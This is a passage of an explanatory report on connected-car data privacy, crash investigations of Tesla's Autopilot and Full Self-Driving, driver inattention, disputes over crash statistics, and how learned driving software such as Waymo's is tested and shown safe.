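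The United States has no general federal privacy law, though about 20 states have their own, and the FTC can act against unfair or deceptive practices nationwide. The FTC's case against General Motors was its first action on data from connected vehicles and came eight years after GM's first deal with Verisk. NHTSA regulates cars, but its authority over the data they record is unclear. In 2017 GAO reported that carmakers found the agency's role in data privacy unclear.

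California goes further than most states. Since 2023 its law has limited how long companies may keep data and whether they may use it for a new purpose. The settlement with General Motors was the first in which the state's justice department enforced these limits. Californians can also use one online form to tell more than 575 registered data brokers to delete their records. General Motors is one of the registered brokers, according to Bloomberg Law's *General Motors to Pay $12 Million to End Driver Data Probe* (2026).

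### People who never agreed

Most of these laws rely at least partly on consent, which suits a phone with one user better than a car. The buyer accepts the terms, often at the dealership, but the buyer's teenage children, a friend who borrows the car and the next owner may never see them. Passengers have no screen on which to refuse. When Toyota answered the data request that Gillespie and Wilson describe, it withheld some data because releasing it might compromise the privacy of other people who had driven or ridden in the car. That was a fair reason to withhold the data from the owner, but Toyota still had it, and those other people had no obvious way to request it.

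Pedestrians and cyclists are in an even weaker position, and European regulators have tried to protect them in other ways. In 2022 the data protection authority of Lower Saxony fined Volkswagen €1.1 million over a test car that had filmed traffic in Austria to develop driver assistance. The car lacked the signs required to tell other road users about the cameras, and Volkswagen had not assessed the privacy risks beforehand. The authority did not object to the research itself.

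The Dutch regulator investigated Tesla's Sentry Mode, which films the surroundings of a parked car to catch vandals. During the investigation, Tesla changed the feature with a software update. The cameras now start recording only when someone touches the car, and the headlights flash to alert people nearby. Passers-by still can't refuse to be filmed, but the cars record much less footage of people who are just walking past.

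## What happened when unfinished driver assistance was sold to the public?

Driver assistance steers, brakes and accelerates, but the driver has to keep watching the road and take over when it makes a mistake. Tesla sold such systems to the public while still developing them, and used recordings from customers' cars to improve them. Some customers stopped paying attention. NHTSA linked foreseeable misuse of Tesla's Autopilot to at least 13 fatal crashes. Tesla's software can do far more now than it could then. Independent researchers have found little evidence that this kind of automation prevents crashes, although Tesla publishes crash rates that make its software look much safer than ordinary driving.

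### Testing on customers

Software companies label a product "beta" when it is good enough for outsiders to try but probably still has faults. Tesla used the label for Autosteer, a lane-keeping feature it sent to customers' cars over the air in October 2015. Autopilot combines Autosteer with a cruise control that adjusts to the traffic ahead. A more ambitious system, Full Self-Driving (FSD), also makes turns and responds to traffic lights. A few customers received it in 2020, and by the end of 2022 Tesla had opened it to every North American customer who had paid for it.

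Customers accept that the driver is responsible at all times. Their cars send Tesla video of crashes, near misses and ordinary driving. Workers label the video, engineers use it to train the next version of the software, and Tesla sends that version to the cars. A Reuters investigation republished by Carrier Management reports that the labelling staff in Utah grew to about 300 by mid-2025. Another team, in California, reviewed near misses with pedestrians.

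Customers provide far more driving than employees could. Tesla's *Article 39*, a submission to European regulators, reports nearly two billion miles driven with FSD in 2025. Tesla's engineering drivers covered about 793,000 miles in eight European countries, with no collisions that Tesla blamed on the system. That distance is too short to prove much. According to Tesla figures in TeslaMagz's *Tesla FSD safety data goes public with real-time live counter*, Teslas driven manually with active safety features such as automatic braking have one major collision every 2.3 million miles. At that rate, a driver without FSD would have had about a 70% chance of covering 793,000 miles without a major collision.

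Trained test drivers are paid to watch the system, know what has changed in the new version, and report its mistakes. A customer wants to get home and may have bought the system because driving is tiring. But Uber's crash in Tempe showed that even a paid operator can stop watching, so training is not enough by itself.

Tesla's early releases of FSD included both mistakes and deliberate risks. In October 2021, Tesla withdrew a new version within about a day because it could trigger false collision warnings and sudden braking, and then recalled 11,704 cars. A few months later, the company removed a function that let cars roll slowly through some stop signs. That function was intentional, so more testing would not have exposed it as a fault.

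FSD counts as driver assistance because of how Tesla intends people to use it. The engineering society SAE classes a system as Level 2 if the driver must supervise it constantly. Tesla stresses that the level describes who is responsible, regardless of what the software can do. Customers can therefore help develop software that Tesla hopes will one day drive unsupervised, while the company avoids the permits, driver training and reports that California requires for tests of autonomous cars.

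### Why drivers stop watching

In 1993 the psychologists Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh asked volunteers to fly a simulated aircraft while an automatic system monitored the engines. The volunteers caught about four in five of the system's failures when its reliability kept changing, but only about a third when it stayed constant. People have little reason to keep checking something that nearly always works, and researchers call the resulting lapse in attention automation complacency.

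A better system can therefore be more dangerous for a time. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a car makes a serious mistake every 50 miles and its nervous driver fails to correct one in 1,000 of them. That driver would crash once every 50,000 miles. An update then reduces the mistakes to one every 5,000 miles, but the driver starts looking at a phone and misses one in five. The driver would now crash once every 25,000 miles. Crashes have doubled, although the software makes a hundredth as many mistakes. A system that hardly ever failed would be safer again, but Tesla can't assume that each improvement in the software makes the supervised car safer.

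A distracted driver also needs time to take over. Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton (2017) tested 26 drivers in a simulator and found that they took about 2 to 26 seconds to resume control after a non-urgent prompt. People react faster in an emergency, but they still have to look up, understand what is happening and decide what to do.

Drivers can become less attentive as they get used to driver assistance. In a study by IIHS and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, drivers who had used Volvo's lane-centring system for a month were more than twice as likely to show signs of inattention as when they started.

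Tesla argues that its camera and warnings keep drivers alert. It reports that drivers using FSD on motorways show 67% fewer signs of fatigue than drivers of its manually driven cars. It also examined 513 million lane changes and found that the car had warned the driver about attention in the previous seven seconds in only 2.5% of them. Less tiring driving would be a benefit, but the lane-change figure counts warnings, so it misses any driver who was daydreaming with eyes on the road.

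### The same crash three times

On 7 May 2016 Joshua Brown was using Autopilot in a Tesla Model S on a highway near Williston, Florida, when a lorry turned across the road. Neither Brown nor the car braked, and the car went under the trailer, killing him. NHTSA estimated that he could have seen the trailer for at least seven seconds before the crash. The NTSB found that the car had detected his hands on the wheel for only 25 seconds of the 37 minutes that Autopilot was on during the trip.

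NHTSA closed its investigation in January 2017 without identifying a defect trend. By then Tesla had added a "strike out" rule that disabled Autopilot for the rest of a drive if the driver ignored its warnings. NHTSA also published a calculation that crashes had fallen by almost 40% after Tesla installed Autosteer, a figure Tesla quoted widely. In 2019 the statistician Randy Whitfield, who had obtained the data through a lawsuit, showed that mileage was missing for most of the cars. In the cars with complete records, the crash rate had risen by 59%. That group was too small and unusual to show that Autosteer was dangerous, but the claimed benefit had no sound basis.

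In 2017 the NTSB asked Tesla and other makers to restrict driver-assistance systems to the roads they were designed for, and to find a better way to check that drivers were paying attention. Tesla kept letting drivers use Autopilot on roads with crossing traffic. In March 2019 another Tesla on Autopilot drove under a crossing lorry in Delray Beach, Florida, killing the Tesla's driver, Jeremy Banner. A third fatal crash with a turning lorry followed in Warrenton, Virginia, in July 2023.

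Such crashes may have become rarer per mile, but they still happened after seven years of collecting data from a huge fleet. Limiting Autopilot to motorways without junctions would have prevented its use in all three places.

### What NHTSA found in 956 crashes

NHTSA opened a second investigation in 2021, after Teslas on Autopilot hit parked emergency vehicles. By the time it upgraded the investigation in 2022, it had found that drivers used the system where its abilities were limited and that many took no action to avoid a crash (Fortune, 2022). NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) gives the final analysis of 956 crashes initially alleged to have happened with Autopilot on.

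| Type of crash | Number | Fatal crashes |
|---|---|---|
| The front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, person or object in its path | 211 | 13 |
| The car lost grip, for example on a wet road | 145 | 0 |
| The driver apparently switched off Autosteer by accident and left the lane | 111 | 0 |
| FSD Beta was in use | 75 | 1 |
| Another vehicle was at fault | 165 | 4 |
| Autopilot was not fully on, or was unrelated | 81 | 7 |
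| Too little information, or other causes | 168 | 4 |

About half the crashes fitted one of the three patterns that NHTSA linked to Autopilot. For 109 of the frontal crashes, investigators could estimate how long before impact an attentive driver would have seen the hazard. The estimate was at least five seconds in 59 of these crashes, including 19 in which it was more than ten. Where investigators could measure the driver's reaction, 82% of drivers had not braked or had braked less than a second before impact.

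These drivers had met Tesla's requirements for paying attention, which Tesla checked at the time largely by detecting small forces on the steering wheel. NHTSA compared Autopilot with other makers' systems and called Tesla an "industry outlier" for combining weak checks on the driver with few limits on where the system would work. When drivers tried to steer a little themselves, Autopilot resisted and then switched Autosteer off, while other systems let them steer and resumed afterwards.

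This is strong evidence about how people crashed with Autopilot, but it does not show whether they crashed more often than they would have without it. NHTSA couldn't calculate a reliable rate, partly because Tesla did not learn of every crash. Its cars mostly reported crashes that set off an airbag or a similar device, and airbags inflate in only 18% of the crashes that US police record.

### A recall to make drivers pay attention

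In December 2023 Tesla recalled 2,031,220 cars, nearly every one it had sold in the United States. An over-the-air update made the visual warnings more prominent and simplified how drivers switched Autosteer on. It also added checks on the driver when Autosteer was used away from motorways or near traffic lights, and suspended Autosteer for drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention. Tesla did not agree with NHTSA's analysis but carried out the recall.

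By April 2024 NHTSA had doubts about the remedy. Quartz reports that the agency opened a new inquiry because updated cars had crashed and because of the results of its own preliminary tests. Part of the remedy was also optional, and drivers could easily reverse it. The inquiry was still open in May 2026.

Confirming that this update works is much harder than checking a replaced part. The update was meant to change how drivers behave, so NHTSA has to find out whether they look at the road more and crash less. A few crashes after the update do not show that it failed, since even a good warning won't make every driver pay attention.

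### The Benavides verdict

On 25 April 2019 George McGee was driving a Model S on Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car ran a stop sign and a flashing red light at about 62 mph (100 km/h) and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, who was standing beside the Tahoe, and seriously injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

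Tesla argued that McGee alone was to blame. His foot was on the accelerator, which overrode the automatic cruise control, and Tesla said no car at the time could have prevented the crash. The company had won two earlier Autopilot trials in California. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami put 67% of the fault on McGee and 33% on Tesla. Tesla's share of the compensation was about $43 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages.

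Tesla appealed, and in July 2026 the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the appeals court to cancel the award or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation, according to 快科技's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026). They argued that very large damages discourage useful innovation. If the court based the limit on Tesla's share of the compensation, the punitive damages would fall to about $129 million.

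The jury held both the inattentive driver and Tesla responsible. A notice that the driver must supervise, which Benavides Leon had not accepted, did not protect Tesla from all liability, although the appeals court could still overturn that result.

### "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving"

The product names may have encouraged drivers to expect too much. In 2019 IIHS asked more than 2,000 people about driver assistance systems and told them only the names. For "Autopilot", 48% thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel, compared with at most 33% for each of the other four names. Owners presumably learn more than the name, but NHTSA also concluded that "Autopilot" could lead people to trust the system too much.

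California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) accused Tesla of false advertising in 2023. Tesla's website had described a system designed to make trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat". According to the Los Angeles Times' *Tesla’s response to the DMV’s false-advertising allegations* (2023), the company argued that the DMV had known about Tesla's product names since 2014 and 2016 without objecting, and that free-speech law protected them. The first argument has some force as a complaint about the regulator, but it doesn't make the names more accurate.

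An administrative judge sided with the department and found both "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" misleading. California DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025) announced the decision in December. The judge proposed suspending Tesla's manufacturing and dealer licences for 30 days, but the department gave the company 60 days to stop using "Autopilot" in its marketing. Tesla had already added "(Supervised)" to the "Full Self-Driving" name.

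The California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026) confirms that Tesla complied and kept its licences. Tesla had stopped offering Autopilot as a product in the United States and Canada that January (Electrek, 2026). According to heise online's *Tesla sues California agency over FSD false advertising ruling*, the company still sued to overturn the ruling because it felt unfairly branded a fraud.

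Customers have had less success so far. In October 2026 an appeals court ruled that California buyers could not sue as a group over Tesla's claims that their cars had the hardware for full self-driving. Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims* (2026) explains that the judges saw no proof that every buyer had read those claims. The judges did not decide whether the claims were true. The same month, Tesla dropped the "Self-Driving" name in Europe to satisfy regulators.

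Tesla has sent customers mixed messages about how closely they must supervise FSD. On its website, it tells drivers to supervise the system constantly. At the shareholder meeting in November 2025, Musk said Tesla was almost comfortable letting people "text and drive" and expected to allow it within a month or two. Tesla had still not allowed it six months later.

### Full Self-Driving in late 2026

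FSD can now handle many trips with little help, but NHTSA is still investigating how it fails. In October 2025 the agency began examining 2.88 million cars after reports that FSD had run red lights or changed into lanes of oncoming traffic. Xinhua's *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2026) counts 58 reports, including 14 crashes that injured 23 people.

Another investigation concerns crashes in sun glare, fog and dust. Tesla began removing radar from its driver assistance in 2021 and relying on cameras alone. It also updated cars already on the road with software meant to detect when the cameras could not see well enough. In nine crashes, one of them fatal, the software apparently failed to detect the problem or warned the driver too late. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) records that in the crashes it reviewed, FSD had also lost track of the vehicle ahead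 or never detected it.

The fatal crash happened in November 2023. Tesla reported it to NHTSA on 27 June 2024 and started developing an update the next day. Being able to update a whole fleet quickly is of limited use if a company takes seven months to start work on the update. Tesla estimated that this update might have affected three of the nine crashes.

In March 2026 NHTSA moved the case to an engineering analysis, the last stage before it decides whether to seek a recall. The analysis covers an estimated 3,203,754 cars (NHTSA, 2026). In a letter that July, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), NHTSA told Tesla that drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that FSD was impaired, or that they were responsible for avoiding the hazard. Even an attentive driver can't easily supervise a system without knowing when it can no longer detect the road.

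Other evidence shows that updates can help. NHTSA had been investigating Teslas that braked hard for no reason. Basenor, which sells Tesla accessories, reports in *NHTSA Closes 2022 Tesla Phantom Braking Probe* that complaints fell from a peak of 314 in early 2022 to three in the first half of 2026. NHTSA found no crashes or injuries and closed the case.

Former labelling staff told Reuters that each update improved some behaviour and worsened other behaviour, and that the distance between driver interventions rose and fell with no steady trend. Reuters did not see the videos they described, and people whose job is to review failures will have a gloomy view of any system. Their account is still a reason to test each new version, as engineers do with brakes, rather than assume that more data always makes the system better.

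Reports of deaths continue. *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median* (Lambert, 2026) describes a crash that killed Phillip Eastman on a New Jersey highway. A month later, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) identified three more cases in federal records. Carmakers must report a crash if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before it, so the driver may have been steering at impact even when the records list the system as "engaged".

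Drivers' accounts are uncertain too, because a driver who has had a serious crash has an obvious reason to blame the car. After a Model 3 hit a house in Texas and killed a resident in June 2026, the driver told police that driver assistance had been on, according to TechSpot's *NHTSA opens new Tesla crash probe after Model 3 slams into home* (2026). Tesla's logs could often show whether such claims are true, but Tesla asks NHTSA to keep the details of its crash reports confidential. In a letter published by the Office of Senator Markey (2026), two senators called Tesla the only company that does this regularly.

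### Tesla's crash rates

Tesla's best argument is that its customers crash less with the system on. It publishes these averages for North America:

| How people drove | Miles per major collision |
|---|---|
| Tesla with FSD | 5.1 million |
| Tesla driven manually, with active safety features | 2.3 million |
| Average US driver, by Tesla's calculation | 699,000 |

The first figure is based on many crashes. Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven* reports a later update with 830 major collisions in about 4.4 billion miles, enough that chance alone would move the rate by only about 7% either way. The dispute is over what Tesla compares rather than the number of crashes.

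Tesla advertises FSD as about seven times safer than the average driver, which is the ratio of the first row to the third. But Teslas driven manually already travel 3.3 times as far between major collisions as the national average, so more than half of the apparent advantage does not come from FSD. Reuters also found that Tesla counted its own crashes only if an airbag inflated, but compared them with a national figure for all crashes in which a vehicle needed towing, many of which are milder.

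Marco Benedetti, a former NHTSA statistician at the University of Michigan, corrected this in an earlier claim that Autopilot and FSD together were ten times safer, and the advantage shrank to about three times. If the same correction applies to the table, the average US driver would travel a little over two million miles between airbag crashes, about the same as someone driving a Tesla manually.

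Benedetti warned that even the threefold figure did not measure safety, because other differences remained. The average Tesla is 4.1 years old and the average US vehicle is 12.8, and newer cars of every make have better safety equipment. In *New Tesla FSD safety data*, Koopman dismisses the company's figures as "marketing puffery". He has long criticised the industry and testified against Toyota in the Bookout trial, but several other researchers who reviewed the method for Reuters raised similar objections.

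Differences in road type can make Autopilot look much safer than manual driving even if it prevents no crashes. Suppose every car, with or without assistance, crashes once per four million miles on motorways and once per million miles in towns. If 95% of Autopilot miles and 30% of manual miles are on motorways, Autopilot will average 3.5 million miles between crashes and manual driving 1.3 million, making Autopilot look 2.7 times safer. Collision Repair Mag's *Self Assessment* reports Tesla's claim of 6.36 million miles per crash with Autopilot and 993,000 without it in one quarter of 2025, a comparison that has this problem.

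Noah Goodall, a transport researcher in Virginia, adjusted some of Tesla's older Autopilot figures for road type and driver age. After the adjustment, Teslas using Autopilot no longer appeared safer than Teslas driven without it.

Tesla's figures for FSD hold up better under this correction. In its European submission, the company compared FSD with manually driven Teslas on the same class of road, which removes most of the difference in the age and design of the cars and much of the difference in roads. Major collisions were 69% less frequent with FSD on main roads in towns, 50% less frequent on smaller urban roads and 40% less frequent on local streets.

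The comparison still can't show that FSD caused the reduction. Tesla acknowledges that it could not adjust for traffic, weather, time of day or difficult junctions. Drivers may switch FSD off when it starts to snow, so the manual figures would include more of the dangerous miles. Tesla also counts a crash against FSD only if the system was on at some point in the five seconds before impact, while NHTSA uses 30 seconds. If FSD steers the car into danger and the driver crashes ten seconds after taking over, Tesla counts that as a crash in manual driving.

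zecar describes a similar comparison from five European Union countries between April and July 2026, in which Tesla claims that FSD was 5.2 times safer than manual driving. The first people to use a new system under close public attention may also be unusually careful.

An outside researcher could avoid some of these problems by counting all crashes and miles driven in cars with FSD, whether or not it was on, and comparing the totals with those for similar cars whose owners never had it. This would correctly count crashes that happen just after a driver takes over. NHTSA does not normally require carmakers to report how many miles their cars are driven, but in its July 2026 letter it asked Tesla for monthly mileage totals for FSD, Autopilot and manual driving.

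### Evidence from insurers

In 2024, IIHS and its partner organisation, the Highway Loss Data Institute, published two studies of BMW and Nissan cars with and without partial automation. They found no convincing evidence that partial automation prevented crashes beyond those that separate safety features already prevented. Some Nissans with the system crashed less often, but this was also true on slower roads where drivers would rarely use it, so something else about the cars or their owners probably explained the difference.

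The evidence for automatic emergency braking is much stronger. IIHS has found that it cuts crashes into the vehicle ahead by about half. The system leaves the driving to the driver and acts only when a collision is close, so it gives people less reason to stop paying attention. Teslas have both emergency braking and Autopilot, so customers may credit Autopilot when emergency braking prevented a crash.

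The insurers' studies show that adding automation to a car does not reliably make it safer. They covered simpler systems than today's FSD, so they do not directly contradict Tesla's figures.

### Xiaomi's SU7

Xiaomi, a Chinese phone maker, began selling its first car, the electric SU7, in 2024. On the night of 29 March 2025, an SU7 was travelling at 116 km/h on a motorway in Anhui province with driver assistance on. Roadworks had closed the lane. By Xiaomi's account, the car detected an obstacle, warned the driver and began to slow down, and the driver took over about a second later. Between two and four seconds after the warning, the car hit a concrete barrier at roughly 97 km/h, killing three university students.

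The car had warned the driver about inattention earlier in the trip, and eight minutes before the crash it had warned about hands being off the wheel. These warnings may have worked as Xiaomi intended, but they did not give the driver enough time to respond to a blocked lane. Even a fully attentive driver would have had to notice the roadworks before the car did to respond in time.

In September 2025 Xiaomi recalled 116,887 SU7s for an over-the-air update to their driver-assistance system, which might not recognise or respond to some extreme situations well enough. By then, Chinese regulators had told carmakers to stop testing unfinished driver assistance on customers. The crash fits the critics' view of a technology company moving into cars, but many older carmakers sell similar systems.

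### Limits on roads and drivers

General Motors took a more cautious approach with Super Cruise, which it launched in 2017. The system works only on roads that the company has mapped, which at first were all motorways, and uses a camera to check whether the driver is looking ahead. If the driver keeps looking away, the car gives stronger warnings and eventually slows to a stop. Owners can take their hands off the wheel, but the restriction to mapped roads makes the system less convenient, and the company has to keep its maps up to date.

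In 2025 General Motors said that customers had driven 700 million miles with Super Cruise without a crash attributed to the system. Like Tesla's figures, this figure comes from the company, and it depends on who decides what caused a crash. The restrictions do not prevent misplaced trust. In a 2022 IIHS survey, 53% of regular Super Cruise users said they were comfortable treating their car as fully self-driving, compared with 42% of Autopilot users. When IIHS rated the safeguards of 14 such systems in 2024, it gave Super Cruise the second-lowest of four grades. Eleven systems, including both of Tesla's, got the lowest.

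Ford's BlueCruise similarly limits which roads it can be used on and where the driver can look. In early 2024 two Ford Mustang Mach-Es using it hit stationary cars on motorways at night, killing three people. Prosecutors charged one of the drivers with drunk driving, which an eye-tracking camera may not detect. Both cars were on approved roads, but NHTSA's investigation found that BlueCruise had trouble detecting stationary vehicles at high speed in the dark.

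## Can a driving system that learns and keeps changing be shown to be safe?

Engineers can't show that learned driving software is safe by reading its code, because the code contains few of the rules by which it drives. They have to rely on tests, simulation, a written safety argument and road records, and repeat much of this work for each new version. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, has the best published record. Its cars have far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers in the same cities, but it is too early to tell whether they also have fewer deaths. Despite the low crash rate, one software release made some of the cars drive past stopped school buses.

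### Software that learns from examples

Under ISO 26262, engineers write a requirement, design something that meets it, write the code and test it. They can trace the lines of code that apply the brakes back to the requirement behind them. To train a neural network, engineers give it a huge number of labelled images, and a training program adjusts millions of numbers, called weights, until the network's answers mostly match the labels. The network's ability to recognise a pedestrian isn't contained in particular lines of code or in any single weight, so engineers can't trace it to a requirement in the same way.

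Engineers also cannot write a full requirement for detecting pedestrians, because a pedestrian may be sitting in a wheelchair, carrying a mattress or wearing a dinosaur costume. In practice, the training images define "pedestrian", and a reviewer can easily overlook what the images leave out.

Some of the standard's tests also lose their value, such as those that check how each condition in a decision can change the outcome. A typical network consists mostly of multiplications and additions, with very few decisions written into its code, so a handful of images could satisfy such a test and reveal almost nothing about how the network handles others.

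Retraining makes this harder. Engineers who add night-time images to correct one weakness may change nearly every weight, and the network may get worse at something it used to do well. An impact analysis can often rule out effects on distant parts of an ordinary program, but after retraining a network, engineers have to test its old abilities again.

### Modular systems and end-to-end networks

Liotou and colleagues describe automated driving as a chain of detection, positioning, mapping, motion planning and control. In a modular system, separate programs, many of them now neural networks, handle these stages. Each program passes on a result that people can read, such as "bicycle, 20 metres ahead, moving left". Investigators used such records to establish that Uber's software had kept reclassifying the pedestrian in Tempe.

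An end-to-end network turns camera images directly into steering and speed commands. It learns mostly from recordings of human driving, so it can pick up habits that are hard to write as rules, such as how to edge past a delivery van. But if the car hits a cyclist, engineers may not be able to tell whether the network failed to detect the cyclist or misjudged where the cyclist was going. They can train the network to also output the objects it detects, though the steering may not depend on that output.

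Tesla moved Full Self-Driving to an end-to-end network with version 12, which reached most of its customers in 2024. The British company Wayve also builds end-to-end systems. Waymo combines the two approaches by training large networks together but keeping readable descriptions of objects and roads between them. A separate program checks the planned path.

### How many miles are enough?

The most direct test is to drive until the number of deaths shows whether the system is at least as safe as people. If deaths occur at random at a rate λ per mile, the chance of driving m miles without one is e^(−λm). To reach a confidence level C, a system needs this many miles without a death:

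m = −ln(1 − C) / λ

In 2016 the research organisation RAND applied this to the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. For 95% confidence, −ln(0.05) is about 3.0, and dividing that by the rate gives 275 million miles without a death. If a death occurs during the test, the proof is still possible but requires considerably more miles.

| Deaths during the test | Miles needed for 95% confidence that the system is no worse than people |
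|---|---|
| 0 | 275 million |
| 1 | 435 million |
| 2 | 578 million |
| 3 | 711 million |

A system twice as safe as human drivers would have only a 22% chance of passing the shortest version of the test, which requires 275 million miles without a death. Stricter targets require more driving. *A Comprehensive Mathematical and System-Level Analysis of Autonomous Vehicle Timelines* (2025) uses a lower death rate and a safety factor of two, and arrives at 844 million miles.

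### What remains after a software release?

The formula assumes that the system stays the same throughout the test. Waymo's cars covered about 50 million miles between April and June 2026, so at that pace 275 million miles would take more than 16 months. Its software changes long before then. The release behind the school-bus fault was in wide use for about two months in autumn 2025, when the fleet was driving roughly two million miles a week, according to NHTSA. Human drivers would have had 0.17 deaths on average over those 16 million or so miles, so no single version drives far enough to be judged by its number of deaths.

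Restarting the mile count after each release would be too strict if most of the software is the same, but carrying over every mile would be too generous. Waymo pools the miles from all its software versions, arguing that splitting them would weaken the statistics and that researchers pool different versions of automatic emergency braking in the same way. This is reasonable for working out how many crashes the service has prevented so far, but less useful for judging next month's software, because a long average can hide one bad release.

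Failures raise a similar problem. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) considers a program that watches for unsafe driving and has made enough correct classifications in a row to reach 95% confidence. If it then makes one mistake, no number of further correct classifications would restore that confidence under one of the sets of assumptions the paper compares, though the program could recover under the others. A company should therefore decide how it will count failures before it has any, since afterwards it will be tempted to choose assumptions that allow recovery.

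### Lesser crashes, simulation and replays

Injuries are common enough to be informative much sooner. At Waymo's usual rate, 16 million miles would produce about 11 injury crashes. If a new release doubled the rate, there would be about 23, which would stand out. Minor crashes and near misses are even more frequent, but they predict deaths only if they have similar causes. For example, a car that never has minor collisions may still drive into a flooded road.

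Engineers can test each new version in a simulator on thousands of rare situations before it reaches a road. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with its software. In Waymo's own simulation, the software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These results show that the software avoids mistakes people make, but human crashes contain no examples of mistakes that only software would make.

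Engineers can also replay a recorded drive with new software. This works well for checking whether the car now detects an object it missed before. But if the new software brakes earlier or steers differently, the recording doesn't show how other drivers would have reacted. Engineers then have to model those reactions, and the test's reliability is limited by the model's accuracy.

Researchers can speed up testing by making dangerous situations more common in simulated traffic, then statistically correcting the results for the added danger. Shuo Feng, Henry Liu and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2023 that this made testing 1,000 to 100,000 times faster. Such methods make it practical to test every software release, but a simulator can't include a danger that nobody has thought of or recorded.

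### What the newer standards ask for

Three documents address what ISO 26262 and SOTIF leave open for learned and driverless systems. Under ISO/PAS 8800 (2024), the one on artificial intelligence, the work on a network that detects pedestrians would go roughly like this:

1. Engineers turn the car's safety goals into requirements for the network, such as the distance at which it must detect an adult and how often it may fail.
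2. They specify the data. It might have to include wheelchair users, children, rain and darkness, with checks on the accuracy of the labels.
3. They choose a design that limits the harm from mistakes, for example by adding a radar that does not depend on the network.
4. They test the network on data they did not use for training, and look for causes behind its errors.
5. They write an argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, and set out the evidence for it.
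6. They monitor the network in service and decide when new conditions call for more data or retraining.

The second and fourth steps are demanding for rare groups. By the same arithmetic as for controllability tests, engineers would need 299 independent examples without a miss to show that the network misses fewer than 1% of wheelchair users. Three hundred frames from one video would not count as independent examples, because they show the same person in the same light.

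ISO/TS 5083 (2025) applies to the whole vehicle. It gives guidance on designing, verifying and validating systems that drive without constant supervision, including what the car should do when something fails.

UL 4600, first published in 2020, is built around the safety case. Koopman, the expert who testified against Toyota, was its main author. The standard lists subjects the developer has to address and leaves the developer to argue from evidence that the vehicle is safe enough. An independent assessor then checks the argument. The standard sets no maximum crash rate or minimum number of test miles. This approach suits a technology that changes quickly, but makes the result depend heavily on how critical the assessor is.

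The developer also needs safety performance indicators to check the claims in the safety case against what happens on the road. Suppose a developer claims that its cars stay stopped until a school bus has folded in its stop arm. The indicator would be the share of stops for a school bus in which the car moves off early. If that share rises above a set limit, either the claim is wrong or something it relied on has changed.

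### Updating a safety case

A developer can avoid rewriting the whole safety case for each release by recording what each of its claims depends on, such as a training set, a simulator or a program. When engineers change one of these, they can look up the affected claims, repeat the tests behind them and get an independent review of the results. A staged release then lets them compare the new version's safety indicators with the old version's.

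The main difficulty is knowing which claims in the safety case a change affects. Wagner and Gittleman's paper on indicators is a proposal and does not compare companies that use them with companies that don't. Research from 2025 and 2026 supports particular tools, such as crash comparisons and faster simulation, better than it supports the safety case as a whole.

Waymo describes a process of this kind, in which it assesses each candidate release against approval guidelines, uses a safety case to judge whether those assessments are adequate, and checks the outcome against crashes on the road. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarises the peer-reviewed study of Waymo's first 7.1 million driverless miles, in which injury crashes were 80% less frequent than for human drivers. After 270 million miles, they were 82% less frequent. The methods changed somewhat in between, but a large advantage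 that lasts through years of new software and new cities is good evidence that the process works on average.

### Waymo's crash record

Waymo publishes its miles and identifies each crash in its comparison, so outsiders can repeat the calculation. These are its figures for 220.6 million miles without a human driver in five metropolitan areas, up to March 2026:

| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
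|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.71 | 3.91 | 82% lower |
| Airbag inflated in any vehicle | 0.30 | 1.68 | 82% lower |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.23 | 94% lower |

An update in September 2026 extended the record to 270 million miles, with similar results. Waymo estimates that its cars had 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance.

Waymo's researchers took the crash rates for human drivers from police records and traffic estimates for the same areas. They left out motorways and gave more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo drives most. They counted all crashes, whoever was at fault. This is a much fairer comparison than Tesla's, which sets its customers against the national average.

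The researchers also raised the human injury rate to account for the roughly 32% of injury crashes that people do not report to the police. Without that correction, Waymo's advantage would shrink from 82% to about 73%. The airbag figures have no such correction and still show an 82% difference, so the result does not depend on the correction.

Other differences between the human and Waymo figures remain. The human rates include drunk, tired and speeding drivers, so they do not show how Waymo compares with a sober, careful driver. Waymo could not adjust the comparison for time of day. Its cars also travel between trips with no passengers to injure, though this would not affect how often the airbags inflate.

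The comparison also leaves out crashes in which nothing touched the Waymo, because police records don't count untouched vehicles either. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* describes an SUV driver who tried to go around a Waymo on a motorway and hit a pickup truck, which fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. If the SUV never touched the Waymo, the comparison would leave out that crash even if it had happened on a city street.

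### What outsiders have found

The reinsurance company Swiss Re and Waymo compared insurance claims over 25.3 million miles. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers overall, and 90% fewer than people driving recent cars with modern safety features. The newness of Waymo's cars therefore explains little of its advantage. But Waymo employees co-wrote the study.

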